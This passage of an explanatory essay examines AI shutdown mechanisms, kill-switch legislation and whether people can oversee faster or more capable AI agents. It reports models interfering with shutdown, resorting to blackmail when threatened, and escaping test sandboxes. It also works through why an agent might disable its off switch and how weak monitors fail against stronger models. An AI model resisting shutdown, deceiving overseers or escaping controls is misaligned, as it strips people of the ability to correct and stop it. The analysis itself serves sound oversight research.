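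Much of the other advice would leave less to cut in an emergency. The NCSC recommends giving an agent access only to what its task requires. If the purchasing agent can draft payments but only a clerk can release them, the bank has no payment to recall. The NCSC also wants agents to work inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. DIGIT reports that for particularly risky work it prefers a sandbox with no outside connection, where staff have downloaded the necessary tools and information beforehand. That is practical for testing a dangerous model but not for buying sand, because a purchasing agent has to reach suppliers.

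The NCSC also recommends logging what agents do and making each action traceable to a particular system or user. Without a log, the manager would have to ask every supplier whether it had received an order. In 2012, Knight Capital's technicians lacked clarity about who owned their system, who watched it and who could stop it. Earlier NCSC guidance told organisations to settle these questions before deploying an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

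### Pausing first and asking afterwards

When OpenAI's monitoring produces one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, Gulf News reports. This rule would have helped at Knight. It puts the burden of proof on people who want to keep the system running, so the system stops if nobody can work out what is happening. That is sensible wherever a stoppage would do little harm compared with the harm it might prevent. Thirty minutes is still a long time for fast systems, since Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

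Nitzberg suggests going further and building the rule into hardware. Each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a "keep-alive" message every minute. The authorities could then stop a rogue program without having to find it, because every chip would halt within about a minute if they stopped sending the messages.

But chips would also stop by accident. If one message in a million was lost, a chip would stop about every ten minutes in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Engineers could let chips miss several messages before stopping, but an emergency stop would then take longer. More seriously, anyone who could block the messages could shut down every data centre that relied on them. The Indian Express (2026) reports concerns that hackers could exploit kill switches, and adds that changing chip designs could take years. Chips already in use would keep working without any message.

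Companies may also be reluctant to use a switch that works. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned", because a shutdown hurts a company's operations and competitive position. Colonial shut down readily because it feared for its own pipeline. An AI developer whose model is harming strangers has less to gain from stopping, unless it expects to pay for the damage.

### When anyone can download the model

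A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a computer needs them to run the model. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send their questions to those servers, so the developer can cut off every customer at once. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy and run it.

After publishing a model, the developer can take down its own download page, but it can't delete copies from other people's computers. Stopping those copies then depends on whoever runs each one, the companies that rent out servers, and governments with authority over them. If a hundred organisations run the model and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of obeying a request to stop, the chance that all of them obey is only about 37 per cent. The chance is even lower if nobody has a complete list of the organisations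 to ask.

Public weights do benefit people who depend on the model. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it if the developer fails or a government orders the developer's service to stop. Closed weights make a model easier to stop, but each stop is more disruptive because all users lose the model at once. A country that wants to be able to shut down a particular model therefore has to consider this trade-off before the developer publishes the weights. Afterwards, it can still restrict what copies may connect to, for example by requiring banks to reject payments that no identifiable person has authorised.

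### Two American proposals

By December 2026, American politicians had produced two detailed plans for compulsory shutdown powers, and neither was in force.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to do any of these after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

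The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
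- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one way, because the Secretary can act only after an incident, however likely a disaster may be. It is also broader, because three of the four kinds of incident require no damage. Read literally, the last kind could cover a chatbot that flatters its users when its developer wanted honest answers. The main protection against overreach is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident.

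The bill also excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is reasonable because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. But OpenAI says that in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised some of its own systems and others at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developer could argue that all of this happened during a structured test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide. The bill might not apply at all to models that a company has never offered to customers.

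The second plan comes from California, where many of the largest AI companies are based. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to turn off models they directly controlled. He feared it would stifle innovation and objected that the smaller models it exempted could also be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026).

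On 18 September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order that told state officials to convene experts and recommend changes to the law. The changes listed in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) include a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would keep checking. The order did not require any company to install one, although NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reported in a headline that California had mandated a kill switch. Newsom said that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", The Tribune reports.

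Under recommendations that appeared in November, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain its own system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the proposed grounds and procedure.

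| | Federal bill | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| On what ground | A covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk that people will lose control |
| How far the order could go | Action proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive measures that remove the threat, until the danger passes |
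| How a company could object | Petition the Secretary within 48 hours, which does not suspend the order, or ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days | Go to court and seek a temporary injunction, while the order takes effect at once |
| Where it stood | In a House committee in mid-September | Not binding, and in need of legislation |

California's ground is better suited to an emergency, because officials could act before the harm occurs. But it also requires more judgement, because they would have to recognise compelling evidence of a harm that has not yet happened, probably while the developer disputes it.

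Hall found the federal bill still in committee on 15 September, and The Indian Express called it stalled five days later. In November, Newsom was still accusing the federal government of failing to create meaningful oversight of AI. His proposals needed a sponsor in the state legislature, whose members could introduce new bills from 7 December. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the week the recommendations came out, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If the suit succeeds, developers may have a stronger reason to use whatever switches they already have.

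### The case for compulsion and the case against

In a news report reposted by his office, Ted Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His co-sponsor, Moran, adds that AI should keep advancing. Vermeer doubts that companies have the incentives to stop, which helps Lieu and Moran's case.

President Donald Trump argues against new rules by saying that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more guardrails would endanger America's lead over China, NDTV Profit reports. The first argument would be stronger if he had identified a power that lets an official halt a model within hours. The second applies more to limits on development than to an emergency switch, which costs a company little until someone uses it.

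Technical critics say a networked AI system has no single off switch. AI services run in many data centres, with backup systems that keep work going when one site fails. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that the idea of one switch for such a web of technologies is "reductive". This is a good objection to the phrase "kill switch", but a weaker one to the federal bill, which would require each company to be able to stop its own service. A company that can update its model across all its data centres can presumably withdraw it from them too. The worry about hackers is also weaker here than for chips, because the Secretary would send an order to the company and have no remote control.

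A harder problem is that officials may not dare to stop a model if hospitals and banks rely on it, because of the harm an outage would cause. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities or move its users to an earlier version.

Fines might not persuade the biggest companies to shut down a system. A company that defies a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine would be nearly 15 times the daily revenue from a system that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15 per cent of the daily revenue from one that earns $50 billion. The government could also ask a court to intervene, but that would take longer.

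Other critics want more than a kill switch. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy said the vetoed California bill required safeguards before training began, whereas Newsom's order deals with stopping a model, according to UA.News' *Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*. Someone also has to test the switches, and Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories they want to keep working with. The California panel therefore suggested the state consider assigning auditors itself.

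### Would a machine leave its switch alone?

All these methods are easier to use if the machine doesn't interfere with them. A blender can't interfere, but an AI agent that plans ahead might, even if it has no feelings about being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Saying that an agent "accepts" being stopped means here that its program picks actions that leave the off switch working.

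In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) worked out when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off. Their machine is considering an action worth *U* to a person. It tries to do what is best for that person but is unsure what *U* is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the possibilities, and switching off is worth 0. On its own, then, the machine can expect the larger of E[*U*] and 0. If it waits, a rational person who knows *U* will allow the action when *U* is positive and press the switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], and the gain from leaving the switch to the person is

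E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0) = min(E[max(*U*, 0)], E[max(−*U*, 0)]).

The two terms on the right are the average benefit from the good cases and the average harm from the bad ones. The gain comes from the harm the person prevents if the machine would otherwise have acted, and from the good cases the person allows if it would otherwise have switched itself off. The gain is never negative, and it is zero only when the machine assigns zero probability to the action doing harm or zero probability to it doing good.

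Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a long contract for sand. *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Signing at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for the manager is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the contract whenever it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than signing at once, which is the smaller of the expected gain from a good contract (6) and the expected loss from a bad one (4).

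But managers make mistakes. If the manager gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether the contract is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. If the delay also reduces that value by 1, that limit falls to 0.3.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the chance that the agent would be wrong if it signed without asking, so in this example it should defer only if the manager makes fewer mistakes than it does. An agent that was 99 per cent sure a contract was good would defer only to someone who was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. This reason to leave the switch alone therefore weakens as machines become better informed, unless people's judgement also improves.

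The machine's confidence also has to be justified. If a programming mistake makes it certain that every contract is good, it has no reason to wait, even on the bad contracts that the manager most needs to block. Even a well-designed machine may have reason to avoid the switch if it knows things that the person doesn't. Garber and colleagues (2024) proved this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* for a machine and a perfectly rational person who want the same thing but see different evidence.

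### Thornley's shutdown problem

One response is to build a machine that doesn't interfere with its shutdown button, whatever it believes about people's judgement. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that agents whose preferences satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

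Suppose an agent scores 100 points if it runs all day and 20 if someone presses its shutdown button at noon, and there is a 10 per cent chance of that happening. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. If it can disable the button and lose only 5 points for doing so, it scores 95. So it disables the button, and would do so for any loss below 8 points. Designers could also give it 100 points for being shut down, but if shutdown then became worth even slightly more than running all day, the agent would have a reason to get the button pressed.

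Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, while still preferring better results among runs of the same length. Having no preference between two things differs from finding them exactly equal. An extra ten dollars a year in one career would not usually decide the matter for someone torn between two. Similarly, Thornley's agent would not start favouring a shorter run because it brought a slightly better result. It would give up nothing to hasten or delay its own shutdown.

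The idea is attractive because it does not require the machine to trust people's judgement. But Thornley and his colleagues first tested the training method on agents moving around small grids, which are much simpler than a language model that can run a business's accounts. An agent that is indifferent to its own shutdown may also damage the off switch by accident, or start other programs that keep running after it is shut down.

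### What tests and incidents have found

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several leading language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism in tests, in some cases even when told to allow the shutdown. In other tests that year, Anthropic found that its top model at the time would resort to blackmail and deception when its continued operation was threatened, according to The Indian Express. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined Palisade's setting and found that the interference disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

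The result suggests that the models were putting an assigned task first, which is a reason not to infer that they wish to survive. This is only partly comforting, because the agent that scores 100 for running all day disables its button for the same reason, and operators in an emergency can't count on having worded every instruction perfectly.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident exposed a different weakness. A network boundary failed, and that is one of the controls people would rely on to stop a system. The research models involved were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says customer data and its products' operation were unaffected, so the incident provides little evidence of how an ordinary customer's agent would behave. However, the Governor of California counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

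The off switch is therefore safest where the agent can't reach it. The bottle factory could run its purchasing agent on a server that only the manager's account can restart or reconnect, and never give the agent that account's password. The agent's preferences about shutdown would then matter much less. But its orders would still reach the manager faster than she could read them, and she would have to notice the bad ones before she had any reason to use the switch.

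## Can people oversee machines that are faster or more capable than they are?

A manager with an off switch that the agent can't interfere with still has to know when to use it. The agent may take more actions than she can review, or its actions may take effect before she can respond. She may also see an action in time but be unable to tell whether it is harmful. These are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the others. If she hires a second reviewer, for example, people can check twice as many orders, but neither reviewer becomes faster at checking an order or better at recognizing a harmful one.

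### What a supervisor has to match

Ashby's law of requisite variety explains why each obstacle matters. Variety here means the number of different things that can happen, or that someone can do. Suppose the bottle factory's furnace has to stay at a set temperature. The table shows how many degrees the furnace ends up from that temperature for each combination of disturbance and response.

| What happens to the furnace | Leave it alone | Add 10° | Add 20° | Take away 10° |
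|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet sand cools it by 20° | −20 | −10 | 0 | −30 |
| Damp sand cools it by 10° | −10 | 0 | +10 | −20 |
| Nothing | 0 | +10 | +20 | −10 |
| A surge of gas heats it by 10° | +10 | +20 | +30 | 0 |

Every row contains a zero, so an operator with all four responses can always hit the target. If she can only leave the furnace alone or add 20°, she can at best limit the results to two, 0 and +10. No column in the table repeats a number, which means that no response gives the same result for two different disturbances. When that is true, Ashby's general rule is that the number of different results is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, which here is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. To get the same result every time, she therefore needs at least as many responses as disturbances.

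As well as having the responses, she has to recognize which one is needed and choose it in time. If she can't tell wet sand from damp sand, she has to treat them alike, and the furnace will miss its target with at least one of them. If she needs an hour to decide and the sand changes every 20 minutes, she will be correcting for sand that has already melted. Chin and colleagues cite a related 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which holds that a good regulator must have a model of whatever it regulates.

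The law allows people to control something more complicated than themselves, because it covers only the disturbances that threaten the goal, and people can reduce those. If the purchasing agent can order only from five approved suppliers, the manager no longer needs a response to fraud by a sixth. But as Chin and colleagues point out, rules that keep the parts of a system in line with its goals often leave those parts less able to deal with surprises. If all five suppliers run out of sand, the agent can't order from a sixth.

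### Ten reviewers for a thousand agents

If a company has 1,000 AI agents that each take 60 actions an hour, and a reviewer can check one action a minute, the company needs 1,000 reviewers to check everything. With one reviewer for every agent, it might as well have kept much of the work with people. Ten reviewers could check only 600 of the 60,000 actions taken each hour, or 1 per cent.

Reviewers who check a random 1 per cent of actions, and recognise every harmful one they see, will still miss a single harmful action 99 times in 100. They are more likely to catch a fault that repeats. If it causes 100 harmful actions, the chance that all of them escape review is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the reviewers have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. After 500 harmful actions, that chance is over 99 per cent. Random checks therefore work for small, frequent errors, such as charging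 the wrong sales tax, but are almost useless against a single ruinous payment. They also depend on good judgement, because if reviewers recognise only half the harmful actions they see, their chance of catching the fault within 100 repetitions drops from 63 to 39 per cent.

The company can improve these odds by choosing what to check. Suppose a program flags the most suspicious 1 per cent of actions, and these include 80 per cent of the harmful ones. The same ten reviewers can read everything it flags and catch those harmful actions. But they will not see the other 20 per cent, or learn how large that share is. The company could assign one reviewer to check unflagged actions at random, but if six actions an hour are harmful and the program misses about one of them, she will find a missed one only about once in 800 hours.

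The other nine reviewers have a tedious job too. Fewer than five of the 600 actions flagged each hour are harmful, so a reviewer reads about 125 to find one. That takes her about two hours, and she approves all the others.

Better selection doesn't help if an action is final before anyone looks at it, which was Wiener's worry about fast machines. If a payment clears in two seconds and a check takes a minute, hiring more reviewers will not stop a bad payment. The company has to hold payments until someone has checked them, or write a rule in advance that blocks the dangerous ones. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes military systems that leave the final decision to people but can both greatly increase the number of potential targets and cut the time for each decision from hours to minutes or seconds.

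### What happens to people who watch machines

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), written when automated systems mostly ran industrial plants and flew aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people to do whatever can't be automated. This is mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to both jobs. Even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without use, and operators usually have to take over in abnormal conditions, when they need those skills most.

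Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. She also argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator can't check that the computer is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

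People also tend to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. The Straits Times mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

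Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 and 20 per cent.

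In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school named a more extreme version of this habit "cognitive surrender". A person who does this "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own", according to the definition quoted in The Straits Times. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to get some puzzles right and others wrong. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. The pattern persisted when the researchers paid for correct answers and told people how they were doing.

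By those figures, someone who only wants to solve puzzles gains from using the chatbot as long as it is right more than 15 times in 40. Deferring to a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time can be sensible for a person who needs an answer, but it is a serious failing in a supervisor, whose job is to find the 5 per cent it gets wrong. The experiments did not test people whose job was to look for errors, so they may overstate how readily a trained reviewer would defer.

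A study of colonoscopies suggests that supervisors might lose the skill to judge for themselves within months. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and after it was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The researchers did not assign examinations at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The estimate is also imprecise, and the fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5.

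If the AI did cause the decline, regular practice without it might prevent some of the loss. The Straits Times reports that airlines teach pilots how their automation can fail and encourage them to sometimes fly by hand. An employer that wants the same protection has to accept some slower work, even when its machines are running well.

Few rules on human oversight seem to take these findings into account. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that requiring oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Otherwise the person overseeing it may serve mainly to take the blame, a role the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a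 "moral crumple zone".

### A software company that doubled its output

Most of these studies lasted only a few hours or months. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company for 28 months while machines took over most of its programming. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they made to its software within a year. Colleagues can examine, comment on and approve a change before it takes effect. The researchers had records of 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers.

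The company reached its target in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90 per cent of proposed changes. The number of proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review, and the median change had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
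|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An automated reviewer examined it | about 19% | about 84% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | about 39% | about 21% |
| People approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and the total number of changes with comments rose because there were more reviewers. But the number of changes approved without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. The total number of changes tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. He and colleagues conclude that people did not review any faster and that the company kept pace by sending work around human review.

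The software did not obviously get worse. Developers undid about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This counts in favour of automated review, because a collapse in quality should have shown up in those figures. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects and barely reflect how hard the software will be to maintain. Review also teaches engineers how their colleagues' code works. If fewer of them read it, the company may not notice the lost knowledge until a serious fault forces someone to understand the code in a hurry.

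This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies' experience may have been different. Its managers could at least have made the shift deliberately. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

### Must the supervisor be the more capable party?

People often control experts without checking their work. Shareholders can't run an airline, patients can't operate on themselves, and few voters could draft a tax code. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who does it the agent, whether or not a computer is involved. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does, the agent may earn more than the job requires (an agency rent), and the principal may get less than she wanted. *Governing AI Agents*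 (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory, and the law on people who act for others, to AI agents.

Rewards can replace expertise. The owner of the bottle factory hires a buyer to negotiate a sand contract. A good contract is worth $20,000 to her, and a bad one is worth nothing. Hard work by the buyer raises the chance of a good contract from 50 to 90 per cent but costs him the equivalent of $1,000. The owner can't see how hard he works and can't fine him, so she offers a bonus *b* for a good contract. He will work hard if 0.9*b* − 1,000 is at least 0.5*b*, so the bonus must be at least $2,500.

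On average she pays him 0.9 × $2,500 = $2,250, of which $1,000 covers his effort and $1,250 is rent. That leaves her with $18,000 − $2,250 = $15,750, compared with $10,000 if she offers no bonus and he doesn't try. She doesn't need to know anything about negotiation as long as she can recognise a good contract when she gets one.

The calculation already assumes that the buyer works out perfectly what is best for him, so a cleverer buyer would not change the result. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point about AI in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He argues that economic models of delegation typically assume perfectly rational agents and find limited and modest rents. He thinks it plausible that losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so that people and machines both gain as the machines improve. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off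 choosing cleverer ministers.

Hanson accepts that agents are harder to control when they can hide what they know and do, when luck obscures the results, when nobody else could do their job, and when they can easily coordinate with one another. Luck alone can make the owner's bonus not worth paying. If hard work raises the chance of a good contract only from 50 to 60 per cent, the bonus has to be $10,000 to motivate the buyer. She would pay $6,000 on average and keep only $6,000 of the contract's expected $12,000, so she would do better to offer no bonus and put up with a lazy buyer.

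### What if nobody can recognise good work?

Hanson was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), who had argued in *What failure looks like* that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. In Christiano's example, a campaign that wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. But if it wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error won't help, because no quick result shows whether he decided well.

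Christiano expects powerful machines to widen this gap. In passages Hanson quotes, advisers manipulate investors into thinking they have had an impact, and police forces reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. A bottle company that rewards an agent for reducing complaints faces a small version of the problem. The agent could improve the bottles or make the complaint form harder to find, and a more capable agent would be better at both. The owner of the sand contract could rely on rewards because she could tell a good contract from a bad one. Christiano argues that people can't make that kind of judgment about many of the things they care about most.

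*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) reports historical evidence against his view. The researcher Ben Garfinkel observed that, since the Industrial Revolution, societies have relied on a growing number of such measures and pursued them harder, while life has generally improved. This is a good reason to doubt that imperfect measures inevitably lead to disaster. Customers soon complain when a factory manager meets his quota with cracked bottles, but the historical record is less reassuring about cases where people can't see the damage.

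Hanson and Christiano may also disagree less than they appear to. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he expected machines to collect ordinary agency rents, not unusually large ones, until the machines had more influence over the future than people did. The greatest harm would come from how the machines used that influence, which models of delegation do not cover.

The economists' models may not fit AI. Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and consulted specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson cite Stuart Russell's example of people who ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic, which it does with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The owner of the bottle factory could set the right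 bonus because she knew that her buyer would either work or slack, but she could not have set one to deter an action she had never thought of.

Hanson replied that critics can always object to a theory's assumptions, and that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to make the case. He is right that a gap in the literature is not evidence of danger, but it doesn't show safety either, and two papers are too few to support much confidence about principals who are outmatched by their agents. One reader also criticised Carlier and Davidson for not explaining how they searched the literature, so they may have missed relevant work.

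Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, raised a different objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Delegation is fairly safe in ordinary life because institutions can detect and punish an agent who cheats, but he doubts people can count on institutions to do this with powerful AI agents. The twelve-year-old monarch's ministers face judges, generals and rival ministers as clever as they are. If machines were more capable than everyone, only other machines could fill those roles.

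Readers of Armstrong's post pointed to real child rulers who had lost their thrones. One reader objected that advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. If advisers deposed children no more often than adults, that would be some evidence that the gap in ability matters little. Examples of deposed children can't settle this without a count of the child rulers who kept their thrones.

### Weaker judges of stronger models

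AI researchers have begun to test this question by having a weaker AI system supervise a stronger one, which they call scalable oversight. In one method, debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that an expert opponent will expose a lie that the judge would have missed. Another method trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measures whether the strong model can outperform the weaker one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that theorists have proved guarantees for some forms of debate. They have also studied when debate still works against obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that is very hard to locate.

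In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability between it and the system it oversees. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini", and rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If a Guard's rating in a game is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one time in 11.

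How much general ability improves skill depends on the game and the role, so the researchers fitted separate curves for Guards and Houdinis. They used these curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the strongest Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the weaker side has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a hidden killer by discussion and vote | 13.5% |
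| Debate | A judge picks the right side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector finds harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a role-playing exercise | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than it is, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Still, it is encouraging that more capable judges were right more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did have an advantage, but mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

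The estimates already allow for supervision in stages, in which people could use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then trust that model to oversee the next. For this to work, every stage has to succeed. Suppose Guards have a 200-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill to either side, and the final Houdini is 500 points more capable than the first Guard. With one stage, the Guard is 300 points behind and wins 15 per cent of the time. With two, each Guard is 50 points behind and wins 43 per cent of the time, so both win 18 per cent of the time. With three, each Guard is slightly ahead and wins 55 per cent of the time, but all three win only 16 per cent of the time. Two stages are therefore the best choice in this example, though they fail 82 per cent of the time.

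These results should be read as evidence about which tasks suit a weaker supervisor, not as the odds of controlling a real system. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, the hidden code was often obvious to people, and acting out an escape is much easier than escaping. A real supervisor could also restrict what the stronger machine can do, which the games mostly did not allow. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks that favour the Guard from the start and in which extra ability helps the Guard more than Houdini.

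A small risk adds up when people take it repeatedly. If each round of oversight fails with probability *p* and a single failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below half after seven rounds if the risk is 10 per cent per round, and after 69 rounds if it is 1 per cent. A supervisor who can recover from a failure is in a far better position than one who can't.

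### When the less capable party can stay in control

The evidence does not support a general rule that the cleverer party always wins, or that incentives always restrain it. A less capable supervisor has a good chance of keeping control where most of these conditions hold:

- She can check a result more easily than she could produce it, as someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one.
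- She can make the check before serious harm occurs, or can undo the harm afterwards.
- She has limited the machine to actions whose consequences people have considered.
- She can compare its work with that of rivals or checkers that do not share its faults and do not gain by covering for it.
- Someone outside the machine's influence can enforce her decision.
- She still does enough of the work herself to recognise a bad result.

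Machine rivals need particular care because they might learn to cooperate. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters could work together to deceive their judge. The manager can make this harder by using models from different developers, keeping them from communicating, and occasionally planting an error to see which models report it.

The bottle factory's purchasing agent could meet all six conditions, so the manager could supervise it even though it has far more information about the sand market than she does. She can compare a sand price with other quotes in minutes. The agent can buy only from approved suppliers, a clerk releases the payments, and the bank will follow the company's instructions even if the agent objects. Once a month, the manager could place the orders herself.

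The same company might ask the same model where to build its next factory. The model could recommend a town based on a thousand pages of forecasts that nobody at the company can assess. A rival model might agree because it was trained on the same data. The owner could still refuse, but she would have little basis for doing so. If she went ahead, she might not know for ten years whether the advice had been good.

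## How long will machines need people to keep them running?

The model that recommends a town for the next bottle factory needs people to build the factory. It also needs them to operate the power stations and replace the worn-out chips that keep it running. Even where people can't judge a machine's advice, they can exert control by refusing to do this work, as well as by switching the machine off. Refusing works only as long as machines need people, and informed guesses about how long that will be range from about five years to forever.

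### Cotra's test

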